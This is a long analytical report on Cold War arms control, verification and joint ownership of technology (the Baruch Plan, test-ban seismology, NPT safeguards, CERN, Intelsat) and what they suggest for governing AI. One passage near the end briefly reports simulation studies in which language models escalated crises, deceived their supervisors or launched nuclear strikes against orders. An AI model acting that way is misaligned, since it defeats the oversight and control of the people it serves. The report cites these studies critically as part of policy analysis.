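Perhaps the simplest explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would not have traded it for anything. Gromyko wrote four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

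This is good evidence, though not conclusive. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and nobody tested whether Stalin would accept an offer that required the United States to give something up at the start.

The American government wasn't eager to bargain either. It had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. It was also confident of keeping its lead. Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and doubted that the Soviet Union had enough good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946, when Baruch presented the plan, the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

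The United States was protecting a monopoly that rested on quite a small stockpile, which Zaidi and Dafoe put at 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Officials valued the monopoly for the diplomatic advantage they thought it would give them and for the years they expected to have before anyone caught up.

Inspection would have been a problem even if both governments had been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other to attack. In the late 1940s American planners had great difficulty choosing targets for a strike on the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and a survey of Soviet mines and atomic plants would have revealed the location of some of the most important targets. The danger was real, since several American generals, including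 Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that would have required Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

But the Americans had good reason to insist on access, since the Soviet test of 1949 took most of their planners by surprise. The Authority would have needed fewer inspectors than a simple ban would have, but its geologists would still have had a permanent right to enter any region. The conflict over access seems the most convincing explanation, because it doesn't depend on Stalin's ambitions or Baruch's vanity.

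Baruch negotiated badly. He made the Security Council veto his central issue, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could go to war without a Council vote. Having told the American public that the veto was vital, Baruch could not easily give way on it. The scientists might have caught some of these errors, but they spent much of 1946 fighting over who would control atomic energy at home.

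Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. They think no wording would have worked unless the world had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had already had similar forces. They admit that they are judging from a single case.

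That view is probably right about a plan this ambitious, but something smaller may have been possible. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), an essay on what the episode means for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so an agreement no longer required it to accept permanent inferiority.

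### Would a similar offer work for AI?

Suppose Washington proposed that the United States and China each declare their large data centres and, once inspectors had verified the lists, stop training models above an agreed size. China would have to reveal how much computing hardware it had obtained despite American export controls, and where it kept it, while American companies went on training. Baruch's plan put the steps in the same order, and Beijing would have the same reason to refuse as Moscow did. Beijing might answer that the United States should lift the chip controls first, but Washington would then lose its main advantage before it had learned anything about China's data centres.

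AI may be easier to negotiate over in one respect, because each side could make concessions in small steps. A country that gives up an advantage worth 12 all at once loses all 12 if the other side cheats. If it gives up the advantage in 12 equal steps, and can check that the other side has matched each one before taking the next, it never risks more than 1. This was hard in 1946 because only the United States had bombs, so even its last few were worth a great deal. The United States and China both have capable models and large data centres, and could open or limit them a few at a time.

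However, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A leader in AI may therefore never feel it has enough to stop.

Rivals will probably also see any proposal from the leading country as unfair. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND blame the failure of the 1946 plan on a Soviet belief that it would cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A cap on models at today's level would lock in the American lead, and Trump's boasts about that lead would make it harder to present the cap as anything else. The United States would be just as suspicious of a Chinese proposal to stop immediately, because a halt benefits the side that is behind.

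It might help if specialists from both countries wrote the first draft together. The American consultants had called their report "a place to begin", but Baruch turned it into a position to defend. Boudreaux and colleagues are less hopeful about drafting, arguing that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable, and that major powers will need a shared idea of what stability in AI means before they can agree on much.

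The time for agreement may also be short. Hiroshima and the war had made radical ideas respectable, but only briefly. In February and March 1946, while the consultants were still writing, the exposure of a Soviet spy ring, a crisis over Soviet troops in Iran and Winston Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech damaged trust. Only nine months passed between the consultants' report and the final vote. The political opportunity ended well before the technical opportunity provided by the American monopoly, which lasted until 1949.

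With AI the technical opportunity may be the shorter of the two, since Finke puts the American lead at months. No AI disaster has yet persuaded the public as Hiroshima did. If one does create an opening, governments will probably turn to whatever plan is ready. The consultants of 1946 had seven weeks to prepare theirs and made a mistake about plutonium, so specialists have good reason to work out the details now.

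*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It also describes the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic, but that description doesn't fit the 1946 plan, under which an international body would have owned mines on Soviet soil.

An AI version of the plan would also need extensive powers. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived the consultants' idea of international control for emerging technologies. For AI, this could mean that only one international body may train models above a certain size, so any other large training run would itself be a warning. The body would have to control advanced chips as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium, although chips have many more ordinary uses. Companies would also be much harder to win over. DuPont, which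 ran the wartime plutonium plant, was glad to leave the field in 1946, whereas an AI authority would take over the business in which four American companies are investing more than $700 billion this year.

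## How did scientists help nuclear rivals agree on limits?

More than a decade after the Baruch Plan, the United States still wanted inspection before any ban on weapons, and the Soviet Union still wanted the ban first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how both governments looked for a small first step and settled on a ban on nuclear tests. Fallout had made testing unpopular, especially after an American explosion in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Distant instruments might also detect a test, which gave scientists a technical question to work on.

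President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats met. Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he agreed in May 1958.

### A network designed from one explosion

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* calls the conference in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

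The experts thought tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect, because the sound waves and radioactive debris travel a long way. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, and about ten earthquakes a day make waves as large as those from a small bomb. The experts accepted one way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, which was to check whether the ground first moved up or down. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down in at least some places. Several stations have to record that first movement clearly, so identifying weaker explosions requires more stations.

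The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, but two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT). *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the British physicist William Penney then suggested 160 to 170 posts and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a network based on his plan.

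According to the experts' report, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. That meant two to eight suspicious events a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The West wanted an inspection after each one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for every member.

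These estimates relied on measurements from a single underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada.

### The same data, read two ways

In October 1958 the United States exploded more bombs underground, in a series called Hardtack II. The new measurements suggested that underground explosions were harder to identify than Rainier had implied. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that the proposed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five.

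Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959 to settle these questions. Barth, who read the transcripts, found that they argued about nearly everything. The American seismograph did not exactly match the one specified in 1958, so the Soviets called its readings irrelevant. The Soviets also threw out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where layers inside the Earth weaken the waves, while the Americans kept them. Choices like these gave two different formulas for how an explosion's seismic magnitude M depends on its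 yield Y in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The difference of about half a point mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000.

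Every scientist's position matched his nationality. Barth found no instructions to the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviets were insincere. The Soviets wanted to save the 1958 agreement, the Americans distrusted the Soviets, and the measurements were uncertain enough to support either side's reading.

The American estimates were badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes, too weak a seismic network, and that rock elsewhere behaved like rock in Nevada. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, a seismic magnitude that he equated with a 19-kiloton explosion was later found to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons.

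The United States had meanwhile raised its spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to around $18 million a year. By the late 1960s, its scientists could monitor underground tests to the standard it had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

### What the 1963 treaty left out

The three nuclear powers had stopped testing at the end of 1958 while they negotiated. They had no treaty, and Eisenhower declared a year later that the United States was free to resume. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a huge series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation, and the United States was not able to test in the atmosphere again until the following April. This was a breakout, in which one side leaves an arrangement to gain an advantage before the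 other can respond.

By 1962 the main dispute was over the number of inspections on Soviet territory. Washington had lowered its demand from 20 a year to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev would accept two or three. That September, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes". The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, are an early example of track-two diplomacy, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. Within months Moscow adopted the black-box proposal as a replacement for inspections, but Washington wanted both.

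The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement. In July 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand for a pause in underground testing, and within weeks the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and does not mention verification. Each country would rely on "national technical means", which are its own instruments outside the other's borders.

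Scientists had therefore influenced which tests the treaty covered, partly through a mistaken estimate. But better seismology might not have been enough for a full ban. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies, and Richards and Zavales doubt that Kennedy could have won enough Senate votes even if the two leaders had agreed on how many inspections to allow. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

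### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The Soviet ambassador sent his coded telegrams through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle. To save time, Khrushchev had Radio Moscow broadcast his acceptance of Kennedy's terms.

In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working at the end of August. The planners chose teleprinters, rather than the red telephone of popular image, because leaders who talk through interpreters can misunderstand each other and answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language. The messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A Norwegian machine that anyone could buy encrypted them, so neither country had to reveal its own ciphers.

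When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. A message like this helps if the sender is telling the truth and the other side has some reason to believe it. Neither government had much reason to refuse the hotline, because it dealt with a danger that both wanted to avoid.

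### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. If stopping one warhead takes two interceptors, and each interceptor costs as much as a warhead, the defender must spend twice as much as the attacker to keep up. The attacker can also keep adding warheads or cheap decoys. The Soviet participants, who considered defending one's own population obviously right, were mostly unconvinced.

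The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Johnson much the same at their summit in New Jersey in June 1967. But the scientists kept meeting, partly through a smaller Soviet–American group led by the chemist Paul Doty and the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, privately urged the Soviet leadership to accept the American proposal that both countries give up missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who traced these contacts in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), thinks they helped change Soviet policy.

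American scientists also argued against missile defense at home. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* in 1968 how decoys could defeat the planned American system, and the following year the Senate approved the system by a single vote. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site, and forbade interference with the satellites each used to check on the other.

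Moscow also had a simpler reason to sign, since its own missile defence system worked poorly and the Americans were about to build a better one. The timing fits this explanation as well as it fits the scientists' influence, and both probably mattered. Without the scientists' argument, though, Soviet leaders might have seen a limit on defences as a concession rather than as protection for their own deterrent.

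After the treaty, both countries kept competing in offensive weapons and went on fitting several warheads to each missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the Cold War nuclear order contradictory because the superpowers sought stability while competing for dominance.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

By the 1960s both superpowers also worried about other countries getting the bomb. In 1953 Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under strict rules, which led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote and supervise it. Large scientific conferences in Geneva in 1955 and 1958 spread this knowledge widely, though the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that no participants came from the People's Republic of China.

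The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of countries. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. The rest promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Many of the others think the five have neglected that promise.

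Safeguards start with a country's declaration of its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Each plant keeps accounts, much like a bank. Inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result should be zero, but measurements are never exact. The IAEA therefore looks for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is in a form that could quickly be used in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect the loss within a month.

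This is much harder at a large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error in its yearly balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they should raise one when about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg is missing. A real loss must be twice that, about 264 kg, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. A thief could take well over 200 kg, enough for more than 25 bombs, with a fair chance of escaping notice. Calculating the balance more often helps, as do the cameras and seals, but accounting alone cannot protect such a plant.

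The worst inspection failure was in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country had run a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at a site where they had regularly checked the declared material. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that countries can choose to sign. It gives inspectors wider access and lets them test dust and soil for traces of undeclared work.

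The consultants behind the 1946 plan thought inspecting national plants was nearly hopeless. Inspection has worked better than they expected, though not perfectly. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. Security guarantees and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many countries, so inspectors deserve only part of the credit.

### Seismometers and safety locks

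In 1986 American scientists monitored a Soviet nuclear test site without their government's help. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July its seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, and the two groups set up three stations around the test site. Soviet scientists later worked at similar stations around the Nevada site. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped testing the previous summer and wanted the United States to do the same. Yevgeny Velikhov, who arranged the agreement for the Academy, was one of his advisers.

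The project showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its soil, which American officials had long doubted. It also helped with an old technical dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably breaking the treaty. But the rock at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves unusually well, so a formula designed for the Nevada site overestimates the size of Soviet tests. Using the formulas that Richards and Zavales give for the two sites, a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test would be estimated at about 470 kilotons if an analyst applied the Nevada formula.

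In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later they ratified the 1974 treaty. But Reagan did not want a complete test ban, and the scientists could not persuade him to accept one. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests.

Sharing safety technology with a rival raises a different problem, because explaining how to keep a weapon safe may reveal how it works. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. His officials wanted the Soviets to adopt something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans too. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech that December. In the 1990s, the US government reportedly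 refused to share the technology with China.

Jeffrey Ding compared such decisions in a 2024 study that Hatz summarises. He found that complex safety technologies need close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A speech can explain the basic idea of a coded lock, but modern locks are built into the warhead, so teaching someone to make one means discussing the warhead's design. Similarly, companies could more easily tell a foreign rival that they test models for dangerous skills than let it watch the tests.

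### Did the experts change what governments wanted?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas set out a theory of how experts might help rival governments agree. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and policy aims. In his account, a government facing a problem it does not understand asks these experts for advice. They tell officials how to achieve their goals, but may also change what officials think is in their country's interest. Some of the experts take government jobs, and their foreign contacts bring the same ideas to other governments.

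Around 1960, Thomas Schelling and a small group of American strategists and scientists worked out why rivals might limit their weapons. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration. Their ideas then reached Moscow through the Pugwash conferences and official talks. The political scientist Emanuel Adler regards the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as the main result.

Sceptics reply that governments listen to experts when they already want a deal, and otherwise use them as cover. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* provides some evidence of this. At the meeting where Eisenhower's science adviser explained the Hardtack data, American officials also discussed how a breakdown in the talks would look to the public, and thought that one over controls would look better than one over disarmament.

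The 1959 talks also count against Haas's theory. If shared standards of evidence could overcome politics, seismologists looking at the same readings should have moved toward agreement, but they divided by country. A defender might say that these scientists were official delegates and not a real epistemic community. That distinction is reasonable, but if experts count as a community only when they agree, no disagreement can disprove the theory.

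In 1959, Bethe and Latter together presented the theory that a country could cheat on a test ban by testing in an underground cavity, although Bethe strongly supported a ban and Latter opposed one. Bethe evidently cared more about getting the physics right than about helping his side. Professional standards could overcome political differences within the American delegation, even though they failed to do so between the United States and the Soviet Union.

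Missile defence is the strongest evidence for Adler's view, because Soviet leaders changed their minds about their own interests. The 1963 test ban and the 1986 Kazakhstan stations fit the sceptics' view better. A crisis brought about the 1963 ban after five years of technical talks had failed, and the stations influenced Washington much less than Moscow, which already wanted a ban. Experts seem to have had most influence over the details of agreements that leaders wanted for other reasons. They could occasionally change how a government saw its own interests, but this took years.

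### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969, partly on the advice of scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. A country with nuclear weapons had little use for germs that might spread to its own troops. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

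The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet specialists helped persuade the leadership to break the agreement. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, argued that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons. The breach did not upset the nuclear balance, since the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

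In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Meselson looked into this explanation in the 1980s and found it plausible, but good contacts among scientists did not make up for the lack of access to Sverdlovsk. When his team was able to investigate there in 1992, it found that the anthrax had come from the plant. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the Soviet programme had existed.

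*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives three reasons governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the convention. The work involves companies as well as states, many laboratories around the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to check because software is intangible and changes quickly.

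### What remains after New START

New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, recalls in The Public's Radio's *For the first time in decades* that inspectors from each country visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

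The treaty had been weakening for years before it expired. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* reports that inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

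Russia offered to keep to the limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, which says its arsenal is far too small for it to join such talks yet. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source saying that Moscow and Washington were not discussing the matter.

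In November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Reaffirming this together is useful, but it does not limit any weapons.

Much of the older structure survives. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, its safeguards and the partial test ban of 1963 are still in force. The hotline still exists, and both countries have satellites that can count missile silos. Governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in 1996. It has never come into force, but they built most of its monitoring system. The system's design includes 170 seismic stations, as did a plan discussed in Geneva in 1960. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 main stations alone to detect more than people in 1960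 expected of all 170.

Arms control experts told The Public's Radio that they did not expect an immediate arms race. New missiles and submarines take years to build, and the two countries still coordinate in other ways, so a quiet year after February would be weak evidence that rivals can stay stable without coordination.

### What AI researchers are asked to supply

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control for military AI. They point to a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers can partly work out how a model works internally, but not well enough to convince experts everywhere.

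Fujimoto and Benz ask researchers to develop ways to verify that a military system lacks forbidden abilities. This requires first agreeing on how to define and measure those abilities. Governments would also need to decide which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its weights, code, training data or logs, without exposing everything else. Fujimoto and Benz also ask for tamper-resistant safeguards, ways to monitor the compute used in military projects, and ways to detect when commanders are gradually losing control to machines.

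They also suggest that AI systems could one day join epistemic communities and help rivals reach agreements. This seems premature given the experiments they cite. In a 2024 study, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all of them escalated. A later study of 12 models found that some deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders. Those models are old, but a government would still want strong evidence that newer ones behave better before involving one in a negotiation.

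At the 1959 talks, seismologists argued over whether an instrument met the agreed specification and which readings to count, and by then each side knew which answer suited its government. An AI model's score on a test of dangerous abilities also depends on the test's design, including which tools the model may use and how long it has. The 1959 talks suggest a more modest job for American and Chinese researchers who already meet unofficially. They could agree on these details before either government has a result to defend.

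## Have states and companies ever owned a strategic technology jointly?

Under arms control, each country usually keeps its own programme and is expected to let the others check it. Joint ownership could make some of that checking unnecessary, because partners who run a programme together can see what it does. The most ambitious attempt, the 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority, failed. But European governments have run the CERN physics laboratory together since 1954, and from 1964 a group of mostly Western countries owned Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network. Proposals for a joint AI project often borrow from CERN or Intelsat.

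### How CERN shares its accelerators

The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, according to CERN's timeline. In June 1950, at a UNESCO meeting in Florence, the American physicist Isidor Rabi won support for regional laboratories, in which countries would pool money to buy instruments none could afford alone. Twelve states approved CERN's founding convention in 1953. Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, lists West Germany and communist Yugoslavia among them.

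CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) commits the laboratory to fundamental research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. Governments don't have to share information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and a new member needs the consent of all existing members.

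Each member state has one vote in CERN's Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but a new programme needs two-thirds of all members. According to CERN, the 25 members owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays over 120 times as much as Estonia for the same vote.

The largest contributors have some extra protection. According to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), the committee that advised the Council on contributions could make a recommendation only if two-thirds of all members supported it and those supporters paid at least 51% of the total. Germany, Britain and France now pay 48.5% together, so under that rule they could block a recommendation with the help of almost any fourth country.

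Rich countries can accept equal votes partly because being outvoted does them little harm. A country might have to help pay for an accelerator it didn't want, but it could still use the published results. If the project produced a military secret or a profitable product, every member would have more reason to want control.

Rabi seems to have understood this. The historian John Krige explains in Physics Today (2004) that Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory that nine American universities funded together. Brookhaven had an accelerator and a nuclear reactor, but Rabi insisted that the European laboratory have no reactor. Reactors were too closely tied to atomic power, and he expected governments to put their national programmes and private dealings with Washington first. Krige adds in *CERN's early history revisited* that a reactor would have kept out West Germany, which Rabi wanted to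 bring back into European science.

The United States never joined CERN but gained from it. A State Department panel that included Rabi thought Americans were better at applying discoveries than at making them, so more basic research in Europe would be useful to them. The panel also thought international scientific contacts would let Americans discreetly judge what Soviet and other foreign scientists could do. The Soviet Union founded its own joint laboratory with its allies at Dubna in 1956.

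*Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes CERN's attempt to organise cooperation on research with more obvious uses. In 1958 CERN's managers proposed a joint study of nuclear fusion with Euratom, the new atomic energy body of six European countries. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had researched fusion in secret, mainly for hydrogen bombs, and were beginning to publish some of their work on fusion power. France and Italy wanted to collaborate because they were behind, while Britain, which was ahead, wanted only an informal survey. The British scientist Patrick Blackett also warned of trouble over patents.

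The study group met a few times and exchanged reports but never led to a joint laboratory. Britain built its own at Culham, near Oxford, and its first director was John Adams, who had led the effort at CERN. The governments that shared an accelerator could not do the same with fusion research, largely because Britain had a lead to protect. The United States would be in the same position in a joint project on frontier AI.

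### How Intelsat divided control

By the early 1960s the United States was so far ahead in communications satellites that it could have built a network alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research nonprofit Forethought, explains why it chose partners instead. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, which would have been harder to win by imposing an American network. It also feared that AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

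In 1962 Congress set up the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a public mission. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half the shares and the public bought the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat.

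Intelsat's members put up capital, paid for what they used and received a return on their investment. They had free access to Intelsat's inventions and could own ground stations. Comsat managed the system and hired contractors to build the satellites. Companies from a member country could expect contracts in proportion to that country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

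Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 61%. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but that would not produce the minimum share it reports.) Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could not fall below

61% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%.

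The United States could therefore block any decision, but for the most important ones it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a budget, contract or launch, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block these decisions permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

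European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, since everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. The United States could make these concessions by then because it had already chosen the type of satellite it wanted and Intelsat had reached every continent.

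The Soviet Union had little use for Intelsat, since most of its long-distance calls were domestic. In 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik, which stayed small. A rival satellite network posed little threat, and armed forces used separate systems for secret communications. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that allies can share a strategic technology than that rivals can.

In the following decades Intelsat lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States also had less interest in winning friends through cheap communications. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

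### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different projects. The most modest is a laboratory for safety research. Chatham House describes a body that would test companies' models, develop auditing tools and give academics the computing power they lack. Giving each country one vote, as CERN does, could help prevent any one government or company from capturing the body.

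Such a laboratory would resemble the real CERN in mainly producing knowledge. Unlike CERN, which owns its accelerators, it would probably not own the most capable models. It would need access from the companies that do, and they have commercial reasons to refuse. Without a legal duty to share, they could show the laboratory only what suited them. Chatham House also warns that moving safety researchers out of the companies might leave them worse placed to notice new risks.

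Some Europeans instead aim to catch up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a report that the European Commission was considering proposals, inspired by CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. This would give Europe more influence but also add a competitor.

The most ambitious version comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier AI work into one civilian project. They would first build data centres secure against the most capable states, then work together on safety, and only then pool their resources to make AI far more capable. Finally, they would spread the benefits around the world, for example by releasing weaker versions of the models.

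They could start small. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, wait for a rival to match it, and then raise its share to 3%. Commitments could also take effect only once enough others had signed, so that nobody would have to go first.

Brundage thinks companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, and to gain government money and prestige. But he leaves open how they would make money from what they built together, which their shareholders would probably ask about first. The companies would probably also need an exemption from antitrust law.

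### Allied projects under American leadership

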